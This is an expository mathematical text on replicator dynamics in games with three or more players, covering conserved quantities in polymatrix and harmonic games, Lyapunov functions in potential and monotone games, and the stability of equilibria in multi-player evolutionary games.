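| Rock and scissors | $\beta w/2$ |
| Two papers | $-l$ |
| Rock and paper | $-l/2$ |
| Two rocks, or paper and scissors | 0 |

Griffin and Wu let $\alpha$ lie between 1 and 2 and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The game is not constant-sum. For example, with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=\tfrac12$, $w=0.625$ and $l=1$, the three players' payoffs add up to 0.25 when one rock meets two scissors, and to about $-0.69$ when two rocks meet one scissors.

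The even split is always an equilibrium. It attracts nearby populations if $a$ is larger than the threshold

$$a^*=\frac{1+4b+\beta-2\alpha}{3+2\alpha-\beta}$$

and repels them if $a$ is smaller. At the threshold the system passes through a Hopf bifurcation. For $\alpha=2$, $\beta=\tfrac12$ and $b=0$, the threshold is $-2.5/6.5$, or about −0.385. Griffin and Wu set $a$ to 0.01 above it and found, by simulation, a closed orbit around the even split. The orbit repels. Populations that start inside it spiral in to the even split, and populations that start outside it go to the edge.

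The negative threshold conflicts with Griffin and Wu's own assumption that $a$ and $b$ are not negative. With $b=0$ it is negative for all the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that they allow. The conflict is harmless because every payoff in the game is a multiple of $w$ or $l$. Multiplying all payoffs by the same number changes only the speed of play, so only the ratio $w/l$ matters, and the threshold becomes

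$$\frac wl=\frac{4}{3+2\alpha-\beta},$$

or 0.615 in the example. The population with $a=-0.375$ and $b=0$ follows the same orbits as one with $a=0$ and $b=0.6$, which satisfies the assumption.

Griffin and Wu find the orbit in simulations, but their eigenvalues at the corners can be used to prove that it exists. In a population made up almost entirely of rock, paper grows at the rate $(1+\alpha)w$ and scissors shrinks at the rate $2l$. As in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the cycle along the edge attracts nearby play if scissors shrinks faster than paper grows, that is, if $w/l<2/(1+\alpha)$. Whenever $\beta<1$, this bound is above the threshold for the even split. When $w/l$ is between the two values, both the even split and the edge attract nearby play. The state space is two-dimensional and has no other interior rest point, so a closed orbit has to separate the populations that approach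 the even split from those that approach the edge.

In the example, the orbit exists for $a$ between −0.385 and −0.333. Griffin and Wu's fitted formula gives an upper end of about −0.351. They searched by running time backwards from the mix (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), which can miss an orbit even closer to the edge.

Their pairwise and three-way payoffs together make one symmetric three-player game. Adding a fourth player turns it into a constant-sum game with the same repelling orbit. A three-player constant-sum game that treats rock, paper and scissors alike cannot have such an orbit. Its payoffs must cancel when all three moves meet, which leaves only two free numbers, the stake when one player beats two and the stake when two beat one. Every such game has the dynamics of pairwise rock-paper-scissors, and so no limit cycle.

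Zeeman found an orbit shaped like the seam of a tennis ball in a pairwise game with four strategies. Because the game is pairwise, a three-player zero-sum game with four strategies has the same orbit, and nearby play approaches it.

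## Which games with three or more players keep a conserved quantity?

With a third player, a constant total is too weak a condition to conserve anything. To find a condition that is strong enough, take an interior equilibrium $p$ and give each player $i$ a positive weight $m_i$. Adding up the players' rates from the earlier proof, with these weights, gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_i m_i\,D(p_i\,\|\,x_i)=\sum_i m_i\,\big[u_i(x)-u_i(p_i,x_{-i})\big].$$

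The sum is conserved if the differences in brackets, suitably weighted, add up to zero in every state. Several classes of games with many players meet this condition.

### Zero-sum polymatrix games

In a polymatrix game, each player $i$ uses the same mixed strategy $x_i$ in separate two-player games against the other players and receives the sum of the payoffs. If $A^{ij}$ is player $i$'s payoff matrix in the game with player $j$, then player $i$'s total payoff is $u_i(x)=\sum_{j\ne i}x_i\cdot A^{ij}x_j$.

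Suppose that a game is polymatrix and that the players' payoffs sum to zero at every outcome. Because the game is polymatrix, the effects of two players' deviations on a third are additive, so the terms that did not cancel in the three-player proof vanish. The summed relative entropy $L$ is therefore conserved, as in the matching game with $\alpha=\gamma=0$.

The argument works for any number of players. Let $d_i=x_i-p_i$ be player $i$'s deviation, as before. Only pairs of deviations appear in the expansion:

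$$\frac{dL}{dt}=\sum_{i<j}\big[d_i\cdot A^{ij}d_j+d_j\cdot A^{ji}d_i\big].$$

Each bracket is zero. When players $i$ and $j$ deviate and everybody else stays at equilibrium, the bracket is the joint effect of the two deviations on the total payoff, because no other player's payoff depends jointly on $i$ and $j$. The total is constant, so this joint effect is zero.

Boone and Piliouras prove conservation when every two-player game is itself zero-sum. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* proves it under the weaker condition that the total payoff across all players is constant. For example, whenever player 2 shows heads, player 1 might gain an extra dollar and player 3 might lose one. The games between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3 then don't have constant sums, but the total is unaffected. The proof in *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* relies on a 2011 theorem by Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis,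 which turns any zero-sum polymatrix game into one whose two-player games all have constant sums, without changing any player's total payoff.

Like a two-player zero-sum game, a polymatrix game of this kind is a Hamiltonian system. The derivative of $D(p_i\,\|\,x_i)$ with respect to player $i$'s log-ratios is $x_i-p_i$, and every log-ratio changes at a rate linear in the other players' deviations $x_j-p_j$. Since the brackets above are zero, the coefficients form an antisymmetric matrix, and $L$ is the energy. Alishah and Duarte's *Hamiltonian Evolutionary Games* identifies a class of polymatrix games with this structure, including games in which members of the same population also play each other.

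### Players with different stakes

A polymatrix game is rescaled zero-sum if there are positive numbers $\eta_i$ such that $\sum_i\eta_iu_i(x)=0$ in every state. The same proof, with each player's payoff multiplied by $\eta_i$, shows that

$$\sum_i\eta_i\,D(p_i\,\|\,x_i)$$

is constant if there is an interior equilibrium $p$. This keeps every share away from zero, and since the flow preserves volume in log-ratio coordinates, play is Poincaré recurrent. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* proves this for any number of players. Populations may also play against themselves, as long as that game is zero-sum.

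In such a game every pair plays a rescaled zero-sum game, but a network of rescaled zero-sum games need not be such a game if it contains a loop. The weights fix the ratio of stakes between each pair, so the ratios around a loop must multiply to one. They do not in the two-action matching game with $\alpha=0.1$, which is why no choice of weights worked there. A chain or star of players has no loop, so each pair can have any ratio of stakes.

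Some games whose payoffs change over time also belong to this class. Tung Mai and co-authors modelled several species that play a generalised rock-paper-scissors in an environment that changes as they play. Let $y_i$ be the share of species $i$ and $w_i$ the share of the environment that favours it. When species $i$ meets species $j$, it earns the usual payoff plus $\mu(w_i-w_j)$, where $\mu>0$. The share $w_i$ declines when species $i$ is more common than average.

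*Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* treats the environment as a second player. Averaged over all opponents, species $i$'s bonus is $\mu w_i$ minus an amount that is the same for every species, so the species behave as if they earned $\mu w_i$ from a game against the environment. The environment's own equation is a replicator equation in which share $w_i$ earns $-y_i$. With weights 1 for the species and $\mu$ for the environment, the payoffs cancel. With three species, the conserved quantity is therefore equivalent to the product

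$$y_1y_2y_3\,(w_1w_2w_3)^{\mu}.$$

If the environment becomes very uneven, the species must become more even.

Recurrence can take a long time when there are many players. One simulation in *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* has 64 players, and each player's mixed strategy sets the colour of one pixel in a picture of a cartoon character. A rough likeness returned within several hundred steps, but a clearer one took more than 100,000. The general upper bound on the expected return time grows exponentially with the number of players.

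### Triangles of two-action games

*Three Body Problems in Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Nagarajan, Mohamed and Piliouras, 2018) studies the smallest networks with a loop. Three players, each with two actions, form a triangle, and each pair plays a separate game. Each game is either zero-sum or a coordination game, in which both players always earn the same amount.

Suppose first that all three games are zero-sum. Let $x_i$ be player $i$'s probability of heads and $z_i$ the log-odds of heads. By the ratio rule,

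$$\begin{aligned}\dot z_1&=a_{12}x_2+a_{13}x_3+c_1,\\ \dot z_2&=-a_{12}x_1+a_{23}x_3+c_2,\\ \dot z_3&=-a_{13}x_1-a_{23}x_2+c_3,\end{aligned}$$

where the constants depend on the payoffs. Multiply the equations by $a_{23}$, $-a_{13}$ and $a_{12}$ and add them. All the probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$a_{23}\dot z_1-a_{13}\dot z_2+a_{12}\dot z_3=K,\qquad K=a_{23}c_1-a_{13}c_2+a_{12}c_3 .$$

The left side is zero at an interior equilibrium, so $K$ is zero. The combination of log-odds is then a second conserved quantity, so each trajectory stays in a plane. The trajectory also stays on a level surface of the summed relative entropy, which is a closed convex surface in these coordinates. A plane cuts such a surface in a closed curve, and Nagarajan and colleagues prove that every orbit is periodic.

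If $K$ is not zero, the combination grows or shrinks at a constant rate for ever. At least one player's log-odds must then become arbitrarily large, so play approaches the edge. An interior equilibrium requires an exact balance among the payoffs. In one simulation, raising a single payoff in one of the three games by 10 per cent sent play to the edge.

Two players' relative entropies cancel if their weights have the same sign in a zero-sum game, or opposite signs in a coordination game. A triangle can meet this condition for all three pairs only if it has an even number of coordination games.

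| Games on the three sides | Signs of the weights | Play, given an interior equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Three zero-sum | All the same | Periodic |
| Two coordination, one zero-sum | Opposite for the player who coordinates with both others | Periodic or approaching the edge |
| One coordination, two zero-sum | No choice works | Approached a loop on the edge or settled in simulations |
| Three coordination | No choice works | Settles, because this is a potential game |

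If two of the games are coordination games, let player 1 be the player in both. Nagarajan and colleagues show that $D_2+D_3-D_1$ is then constant, where $D_i$ is player $i$'s relative entropy to the equilibrium. They prove a general version for networks that split into two groups, with zero-sum games inside each group and coordination games between the groups. As in a two-player partnership game, conserving a difference does not confine play, so recurrence no longer follows.

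In the simulations, play was periodic when the coordination games were for one dollar and the zero-sum game was for five. When the zero-sum game was also for one dollar, play approached the boundary of the strategy space.

We can calculate the threshold when all the games are versions of matching pennies, with stake $c$ in the coordination games and $s$ in the zero-sum game. The second conserved quantity is $s z_1-cz_2+cz_3$, so $|z_1|$ is at most $c/s$ times $|z_2|+|z_3|$, plus a constant. Far from the even mix, a player's relative entropy is about half the size of the log-odds. If $s>c$, then $D_1$ cannot grow as fast as $D_2+D_3$, so the conserved difference keeps play in the interior and almost every orbit is periodic. If $s\le c$, almost every trajectory goes to the edge.

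Suppose player 1 plays zero-sum games against players 2 and 3, who play a coordination game with each other. Player 1 wants to match the other two, who want to differ from player 1 and agree with each other. The zero-sum games are for one dollar and the coordination game is for $k$ dollars. When $k$ was 0.2, Nagarajan and colleagues observed play approaching a loop on the edge of the state space, with players 2 and 3 moving together against player 1. When $k$ was 5, play settled.

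Players 2 and 3 form a team because the gap between their log-odds changes at the rate $-4k(x_2-x_3)$, and so always shrinks. When all three players show heads, player 2 gains two dollars from player 1 by switching to tails but loses $2k$ dollars with player 3. Player 3 faces the same choice, so both switch if $k<1$. Player 1 then follows them to tails, and play continues in a heteroclinic cycle. The rates near the cycle's corners imply that each round takes $\big(\tfrac{1+k}{1-k}\big)^2$ times as long as the one before, or 2.25 times when $k=0.2$. If $k>1$, neither teammate gains by switching first, and three heads is a stable equilibrium.

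### Harmonic games

The condition at the start of this section does not require payoffs to come from pairs. A game is harmonic if there are positive weights $\mu_{ia}$, one for each action $a$ of each player $i$, such that at every outcome $s$

$$\sum_i\sum_b\mu_{ib}\,\big[u_i(s)-u_i(b,s_{-i})\big]=0 .$$

The bracket is player $i$'s payoff at $s$ minus the payoff from using action $b$ instead. If some players would lose by leaving an outcome, others must gain by leaving it. Ozan Candogan and co-authors introduced these games in 2011 with all weights equal, and Joseph Abdou and co-authors later allowed unequal weights.

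Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games*, give the example of an army that may attack a fortress, which may prepare its defences. The army's payoff comes first:

| | Defend | Do not defend |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | −3, 1 | 2, −4 |
| **Do not attack** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The weights are 1 for attacking, 5 for not attacking, 2 for defending and 3 for not defending. When the army attacks a defended fortress, it does 3 worse than if it had stayed away, which contributes $5\times(-3)=-15$. The fortress does 5 better than if it had not defended, which contributes $3\times5=15$. The contributions also cancel at the other three outcomes.

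The definition has a direct meaning for the replicator dynamics. Multiply the rate of change of each $\log x_{ia}$ by $\mu_{ia}$ and add:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_i\sum_a\mu_{ia}\log x_{ia}=\sum_i\sum_b\mu_{ib}\,\big[u_i(b,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\big].$$

The right side is minus the expected value, under the players' mixes, of the sum in the definition. If the game is harmonic, this expected value is zero in every state, so the sum of logarithms is conserved. Conversely, if the sum of logarithms is conserved, the right side is zero at every interior state and, by continuity, at the corners too. Each corner puts all the probability on one outcome, so the sum in the definition is zero at every outcome. A sum of logarithms with positive weights is therefore conserved if and only if the game is harmonic with those weights. Legacci and colleagues prove the corresponding equivalence for the whole family of learning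 rules that contains the replicator dynamics.

In the siege, the conserved product is $x_A\,x_N^{5}\,y_D^{2}\,y_N^{3}$, where $x_A$ and $x_N$ are the army's probabilities of attacking and not attacking, and $y_D$ and $y_N$ are the fortress's probabilities of defending and not defending.

The weights also contain an equilibrium. Let $m_i$ be the sum of player $i$'s weights and let $q_{ia}=\mu_{ia}/m_i$. The harmonic condition becomes

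$$\sum_i m_i\,\big[u_i(x)-u_i(q_i,x_{-i})\big]=0\qquad\text{for every state }x .$$

If everyone except player $i$ plays $q$, all terms but player $i$'s are zero, so player $i$'s term must also be zero. Player $i$ then earns the same with every mix, so $q$ is an interior equilibrium. In the siege, the army attacks with probability 1/6 and the fortress defends with probability 2/5. The conserved sum of logarithms equals a constant minus the weighted relative entropy to this equilibrium, $\sum_i m_i D(q_i\,\|\,x_i)$.

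Every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium is harmonic, because the two-player proof established the condition with $m_1=m_2=1$. Rescaled zero-sum polymatrix games with an interior equilibrium are harmonic for the same reason, with $m_i=\eta_i$. Every two-player harmonic game is a rescaled zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, up to payments that do not depend on the recipient's own action. The siege, for instance, is a rescaled zero-sum game in which the fortress responds 6/5 as strongly as the army.

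### How harmonic games differ from zero-sum games

With three or more players, neither class contains the other. Replace each mix in the harmonic condition by $q_i+d_i$ and expand. Each deviation can be scaled separately, so the terms for different groups of deviating players cannot cancel one another. For every group $S$ of two or more players, the terms must satisfy

$$\sum_{i\in S}m_i\,u_i(d_S,q_{-S})=0,$$

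where the members of $S$ deviate and everyone else plays $q$. A constant sum guarantees this only for the group of all players. With two players that is the only group, but with three players there are also three pairs.

With three players and three actions each, a game must satisfy 26 conditions to be harmonic for given weights, but only 8 to be strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game.

The Even-Odd interaction with stakes of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 is harmonic, although no payments can make its total payoff constant. The conditions for pairs hold because all expected payoffs are zero whenever one player mixes evenly. The weights 3, 3 and 7 satisfy the condition for all three players, $0.5m_X+0.2m_Y=0.3m_Z$.

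Conversely, Jordan's matching pennies with the balancing payments is zero-sum and has an interior equilibrium but is not harmonic. Play spirals away from the only equilibrium, so no weighted relative entropy is conserved.

The two classes overlap when all players have the same total weight $m_i$. Legacci and colleagues show that such a harmonic game becomes zero-sum if we subtract from each player's payoff what $q_i$ would have earned against the others' current actions, and that this subtraction does not change the trajectories.

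Harmonic games overlap much less with potential games. A game belongs to both classes only if no player can ever change their own payoff by switching actions. At an outcome where the shared function is largest, no player gains by switching, so every term in the harmonic condition is non-negative. The terms sum to zero, so each must be zero, and every outcome one switch away also has the largest value. Repeating the argument shows that the shared function is constant, so no switch changes the payoff of the player who makes it.

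Candogan and co-authors proved that every game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game, uniquely up to strategic equivalence. Abdou and co-authors extended this to any fixed choice of weights. In the two-action matching game, the $\alpha$ part of each player's incentive, to join the other two, comes from the potential game, and the $\beta$ part, to follow one and avoid the other, comes from the harmonic game. The summed relative entropy is conserved exactly when the potential part is zero.

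### Two ways to measure volume

The earlier *A geometric decomposition of finite games*, by Legacci and colleagues, shows that the replicator dynamics preserve volume under the Shahshahani metric if and only if the game is harmonic with equal weights. Under this metric, a given change in a share counts for more when the share is small. They also find that the dynamics have a conserved quantity whenever they preserve this volume, and call the link "quite mysterious" because the two properties are usually independent.

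The replicator flow preserves the Shahshahani volume exactly when it conserves the product of all the shares, which is the harmonic condition with equal weights. This is because the flow preserves volume in log-ratio coordinates in every game, and a flow that preserves one volume also preserves a second exactly when the ratio of their densities stays constant along every trajectory. The density of the Shahshahani volume relative to the log-ratio volume is $\prod_{i,a}x_{ia}^{1/2}$, the square root of the product of all the shares.

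### Conserved quantities outside the harmonic class

The equivalence covers only sums of logarithms with fixed positive weights. The triangles with two coordination games have a conserved quantity with a negative weight, and some of their orbits are periodic even though the games are not harmonic.

The weights can also depend on the state. Suppose that players 1 and 2 play matching pennies, and a third player, who always earns zero, chooses whether player 2 plays for one dollar or three. Player 1 always plays for one dollar. The third player's probabilities never change, so player 2's average stake $c$ stays constant along each trajectory, and

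$$c\,D(p_1\,\|\,x_1)+D(p_2\,\|\,x_2)$$

is conserved. Play cycles from every interior start except the equilibria. But a harmonic game would need $m_1=m_2$ when the stake is one dollar and $m_1=3m_2$ when it is three, so this game is not harmonic.

Abdou and co-authors use a wider definition that includes this example, because it lets a factor that depends on the opponents' actions multiply each player's gains. Legacci and colleagues leave out such factors on the grounds that they can be absorbed into the payoffs without changing which actions a player prefers. But the replicator dynamics depend on the size of payoff differences as well as their sign, so the conservation result does not automatically extend to the wider class. It still holds in the example because the player who controls the stakes never changes their mix.

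### Recurrence

In a harmonic game, the conserved quantity gives every action of every player a positive weight, so no share can approach zero. Together with volume preservation, this makes play Poincaré recurrent. In *A geometric decomposition of finite games*, Legacci and colleagues prove recurrence for the replicator dynamics in harmonic games with equal weights, but leave open whether it holds for the other learning rules in the family. *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* proves recurrence for the whole family and for all weights.

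With three players and two actions each, the state space has three dimensions, and each level set of the conserved quantity is a closed surface like a distorted sphere. The trajectories on it are periodic, apart from exceptions such as rest points. Larger games allow more complicated recurrent motion.

When players update in rounds, play drifts outwards even in matching pennies. Legacci and colleagues show that extrapolation corrects this in every harmonic game. Each player first makes a provisional update, then the actual update using the payoffs at the provisional mixes. If the steps are small enough, play converges to the set of equilibria.

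### Time averages

The time-average argument for two players requires that the log-ratios stay bounded and that payoffs contain no products of different opponents' probabilities. A rescaled zero-sum polymatrix game with an interior equilibrium meets both conditions, so the average mixes approach the states in which every player is indifferent. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* proves that if the interior equilibrium of such a game is unique, the players' average mixes converge to it and their average payoffs converge to the equilibrium payoffs.

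We can compute this limit by solving a linear program, without simulating the dynamics. The program finds mixes $x$ and numbers $v_i$ that minimise $\sum_i\eta_iv_i$, where each $v_i$ is at least the payoff of every action of player $i$. The sum is never below $\sum_i\eta_iu_i(x)=0$, and it equals zero only if every player is using a best reply. A computer can solve the program quickly even for large networks.

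Harmonic games with three-way interactions lack this property because the average of the product of two opponents' probabilities depends on whether those probabilities rise and fall together.

A small change to the two-action matching game with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=2$ shows the effect. Let Y pay X 50 cents when the number of heads is odd, and X pay Y 50 cents when it is even. The bet depends on all three coins. With $h_X$, $h_Y$ and $h_Z$ as the players' leanings towards heads, the log-odds change at the rates

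$$2(h_Y-h_Z)+4h_Yh_Z,\qquad 2(h_Z-h_X)-4h_Xh_Z,\qquad 2(h_X-h_Y)$$

for X, Y and Z. Multiply each rate by that player's leaning and add, and everything cancels. The game is therefore harmonic with equal weights, and the summed relative entropy to the even mix is conserved.

On a small orbit around the even mix where each player's probability of heads swings between about 0.4 and 0.6, the three swings are a third of a turn apart. When Y leans towards heads, Z often leans towards tails, so the average of $h_Yh_Z$ is about −0.0025. X's log-odds return to their starting value after a full turn, so X's rate must average zero. This requires the average of $h_Y$ to exceed the average of $h_Z$ by about 0.005.

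Against opponents who always played these average mixes, X would earn about one cent more from heads than from tails. X plays tails almost half the time on average, so the three average mixes are not an equilibrium. The payoff gap shrinks with the square of the orbit's size, and it is small here because the orbit is small.

The equilibria of this game form a curve on which X and Y have the same leaning $h$ and Z has leaning $h/(1-2h)$. The average of two equilibria is therefore generally not an equilibrium. In a rescaled zero-sum polymatrix game, the interior equilibria are the solutions of linear equations, so any weighted average of two of them is also an equilibrium.

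A weaker property of averages holds in every game. For any action $a$ of player $i$, integrating the replicator equation from time 0 to $T$ gives

$$\frac1T\int_0^T\big[u_i(a,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\big]\,dt=\frac1T\log\frac{x_{ia}(T)}{x_{ia}(0)}\ \le\ \frac1T\log\frac1{x_{ia}(0)} .$$

The left side is how much more player $i$ would have earned per unit of time by always playing $a$ while the others behaved as they did. For a player who starts from an even mix of two actions, this is at most $0.69/T$. The long-run average of the joint distribution over outcomes therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are the distributions under which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. Such a distribution can include correlation between the players that their separate average mixes leave out, such as the tendency of Y and Z to lean in opposite directions.

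## Which Lyapunov functions still work with three or more players?

Harmonic games have a conserved quantity with any number of players, but most games are not harmonic. Some non-harmonic games still have a function that only rises or only falls. In the three-player, two-action matching game, for example, summed relative entropy can rise or fall, but $V$, the probability that all three players match minus its equilibrium value, moves in only one direction.

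### Potential games

In a potential game, one function $U$ of the outcome tracks everybody's incentives. Whenever a single player changes action, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as $U$ does. Let $U(x)$ be the expected value of $U$ when the players use the mixes $x$. The payoff differences in the replicator equation then equal differences in $U$:

$$\dot x_{ia}=x_{ia}\,[U(a,x_{-i})-U(x)].$$

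$U(x)$ is linear in each player's mix, so the product rule gives

$$\frac{dU}{dt}=\sum_i\sum_a U(a,x_{-i})\,\dot x_{ia}=\sum_i\sum_a x_{ia}\,[U(a,x_{-i})-U(x)]^2 .$$

The last step subtracts $U(x)\sum_a\dot x_{ia}$, which is zero. Each inner sum is the variance of player $i$'s payoffs across the actions in that player's mix. The potential therefore rises except at rest points, where each player earns the same payoff from every action in use.

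The proof works for any number of players because it doesn't assume that one player's gain is another's loss. It also works when players have different stakes, as in the weighted potential games that Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) treat in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*. In these games, a change in $U$ equals $w_i$ times the change in player $i$'s payoff, so player $i$'s payoff variance is multiplied by $w_i$ in the sum.

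Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, use the potential to analyse the minority game. An odd number of players each choose one of two options, such as two roads, and a player's payoff falls with the number of others who choose the same one. With three players, incentives depend only on how much better it is to be alone than to be one of three. Let this difference be one dollar. The potential is then 1 if the players split and 0 if they all choose the same option. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are their probabilities of the first option, the first player's equation is

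$$\dot x=x(1-x)(1-y-z),$$

and the other two have the same form. This is the two-action matching game with $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=0$, and $U=\tfrac34-V$.

Suppose the players start at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, so that $U=0.75$. The first player earns the same from both options, while each of the others earns 30 cents less from the first option than from the second. The other two players each have a payoff variance of $0.25\times0.3^2=0.0225$, so $U$ initially rises at the sum, 0.045 per unit of time. In the long run, the first player takes the first option, the other two take the second, and $U$ approaches 1.

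The even mix is an unstable equilibrium. The remaining equilibria have one player on each option and a third who may mix in any way. They form the loop of six edges that was a heteroclinic cycle in the matching game with negative $\alpha$ and positive $\beta$. With $\beta=0$, every point of the loop is a rest point, so play settles on the loop instead of travelling round it. The loop attracts nearby play, but no single point on it does, because neighbouring points on the loop are also at rest.

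Kets and Voorneveld prove the same for any odd number of players. The equilibria with at most one mixing player form a connected set that attracts nearby play, and all other rest points are unstable. With five players, the stable set consists of the 20 outcomes with a three–two split and the 30 line segments that join them, where four players split evenly and the fifth is free to mix. The unstable equilibria have three, four or five mixing players.

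The potential $U$ explains the instability. A mixing player is indifferent at an equilibrium, so shifting that player's mix alone leaves $U$ unchanged. But the other mixing players are then no longer indifferent, so $U$ starts to rise. Since $U$ never decreases, play cannot return to the equilibrium, where $U$ is lower.

### Monotone games

The contractive condition for a single population extends to several players, and the resulting games are usually called monotone. Let $v_i(x)$ list what each of player $i$'s actions earns when the mixes are $x$. A game is monotone if, for any two states $x$ and $y$,

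$$\sum_i (x_i-y_i)\cdot\big(v_i(x)-v_i(y)\big)\le 0 .$$

By the same proof as for contractive games, the summed relative entropy to any equilibrium cannot rise, whatever the number of players.

The condition is very restrictive, however, if each population meets only the others. If only players $i$ and $j$ deviate from an interior state, by $d_i$ and $d_j$, the sign reversal used for two populations shows that the joint effects of the two deviations on these two players' payoffs must sum to zero, whatever mixes the remaining players use.

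With three players this removes every three-way interaction that could influence a choice. Let $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ be the payoffs $u_i(d_1,d_2,d_3)$ with all three players' mixes replaced by deviations. Each pair's total is zero for every mix of the third player, and a deviation is a multiple of the difference between two mixes, so

$$t_1+t_2=0,\qquad t_2+t_3=0,\qquad t_1+t_3=0 .$$

All three must be zero, so a monotone game between separate populations is strategically equivalent to a polymatrix game whose two-player games are all zero-sum. If the game has an interior equilibrium, relative entropy to it is constant and play recurs. If it has none, relative entropy to a boundary equilibrium falls while inferior actions die out, as Fork does in the extended rock-paper-scissors game. A game can be strictly monotone only if members of the same population also interact, as when drivers slow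 down others from their own town.

### Strict equilibria

Because the flow preserves volume, an interior equilibrium cannot attract all nearby play in any game between separate populations. Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, explain how this carries over to the boundary. On a face of the state space, where some actions are missing, play follows the replicator dynamics of the smaller game without them. An attractor that touches a face must contain an attractor of this smaller game, which must touch the face's own boundary. Repeating this step leads to a corner, so every attractor contains at least one pure outcome. An equilibrium that attracts all nearby play by itself must therefore be pure.

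Strict equilibria do attract it. An outcome $s$ is a strict equilibrium if every player would lose by switching alone. Relative entropy to a pure action is minus the logarithm of that action's probability, so the summed relative entropy to $s$ is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that all players play their part in $s$. Its rate of change follows from

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log P=\sum_i\big[u_i(s_i,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\big].$$

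Close to $s$, each player's action in $s$ still has a higher payoff than the alternatives, so $P$ rises towards 1. Relative entropy is therefore a local Lyapunov function at every strict equilibrium, with any number of players.

The matching game with two actions and $\alpha=0.1$ shows how far "local" can reach. Everyone choosing the first action is a strict equilibrium, and $P=xyz$. Let $\varepsilon_X=1-x$, $\varepsilon_Y=1-y$ and $\varepsilon_Z=1-z$. The terms with $\beta$ cancel, which leaves

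$$\frac{d}{dt}\log(xyz)=\alpha\big[\varepsilon_X+\varepsilon_Y+\varepsilon_Z-2(\varepsilon_X\varepsilon_Y+\varepsilon_Y\varepsilon_Z+\varepsilon_Z\varepsilon_X)\big].$$

Except at the corner, the bracket is positive whenever $x+y+z>\tfrac32$. Three probabilities whose product exceeds $\tfrac18$ add up to more than $\tfrac32$, so the product keeps rising once it is above $\tfrac18$. Every trajectory that starts with a product above $\tfrac18$ converges to the corner where all three players use the first action. This includes the earlier starting point of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, whose product is 0.2. The constant-sum version of this game has the same trajectories, so the same region leads to the same corner.

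### One population meeting in larger groups

When a single population plays against itself, interior equilibria can attract. Suppose members meet in groups of $n$, and let $u(y\,|\,x)$ be the expected payoff of mix $y$ when the other $n-1$ members come from a population with shares $x$. Bukowski and Miȩkisz (2004), in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, call $p$ evolutionarily stable if it earns more than any mutant mix $y$ in a population that contains a sufficiently small share of those mutants. As with pairs, this is equivalent to $u(p\,|\,x)>u(x\,|\,x)$ for every other population $x$ close to $p$. The replicator equation gives

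$$\frac{d}{dt}D(p\,\|\,x)=u(x\,|\,x)-u(p\,|\,x),$$

so relative entropy to $p$ falls nearby, and the population converges. Palm proved this local convergence for groups of any size in 1984.

In two-player games, an interior evolutionarily stable strategy $p$ attracts every interior population. At distance $s$ from $p$ along a straight line, the rate above is a constant times $s^2$, so its sign is the same at every distance. In three-player games, the rate also has a term in $s^3$, which can reverse the sign farther from $p$.

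Take a game for three with two strategies, A and B. Strategy A earns 3 dollars more than B when the other two members use the same strategy, and 5 dollars less when they use different ones. If the share of A is $x$, its average advantage is

$$3x^2-10x(1-x)+3(1-x)^2=16\big(x-\tfrac14\big)\big(x-\tfrac34\big).$$

There are two interior equilibria. Strategy A gains share below $\tfrac14$, loses it between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$, and gains it again above $\tfrac34$. A population that starts below $\tfrac34$ therefore settles at $\tfrac14$, while one that starts above it ends up all A. Relative entropy to the stable mix changes at the rate

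$$16\,s^2\big(s-\tfrac12\big),\qquad s=x-\tfrac14 .$$

It falls at 0.25 per unit of time when half the population plays A, but rises at about 1.01 when 90 per cent does.

Bukowski and Miȩkisz classify all three-player games with two strategies, and this game belongs to a class in which a pure and an interior strategy are both evolutionarily stable. Both can be stable only if the penalty for A is large enough when the other two players choose different strategies. With a penalty of only 2 dollars, A would do better than B at every mix and take over the population.

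Although relative entropy fails as a global Lyapunov function here, another function succeeds. With two strategies and a single population, let $w(x)$ be A's average advantage and let $P(x)$ be its integral from 0 to $x$. The share of A changes at the rate $x(1-x)w(x)$, so $P$ rises at the rate $x(1-x)w(x)^2$, whatever the group size. In the example,

$$P(x)=\tfrac{16}{3}x^3-8x^2+3x .$$

It has two equal peaks of $\tfrac13$, at $x=\tfrac14$ and $x=1$, and a valley at $x=\tfrac34$ that separates the populations that move toward one peak from those that move toward the other.

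In four-player games, two interior strategies can be evolutionarily stable at once. In Bukowski and Miȩkisz's example, after rescaling, strategy A's payoff minus strategy B's is 9, −13, 13 or −9 when none, one, two or three of the other players use A. The interior equilibria have a share $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac12$ or $\tfrac34$ of the population playing A, and only those at $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$ are stable.

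Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, give the general limit. A game for groups of $d$ with $n$ strategies has at most

$$(d-1)^{\,n-1}$$

isolated interior equilibria. An interior equilibrium must solve $n-1$ equations that equate the strategies' payoffs, and each payoff is a polynomial of degree $d-1$ in the shares. By Bézout's theorem, the number of isolated solutions is at most the product of the degrees. Pairwise games have $d=2$, so the limit is one for any number of strategies. The equations are then linear, and if two interior mixes solve them, so does every mix in between.

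A game with four players and three strategies can have at most nine isolated interior equilibria. *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* presents a game with all nine, and *Evolutionary dynamics of complex multiple games* (2019) examines one with four stable interior equilibria, one unstable one and four saddles. Relative entropy to any one of the four stable equilibria rises along some trajectories. Arbitrarily close to a second stable equilibrium, some populations have slightly lower relative entropy to the first than the second equilibrium does, so their relative entropy to the first must rise as they converge to the second.

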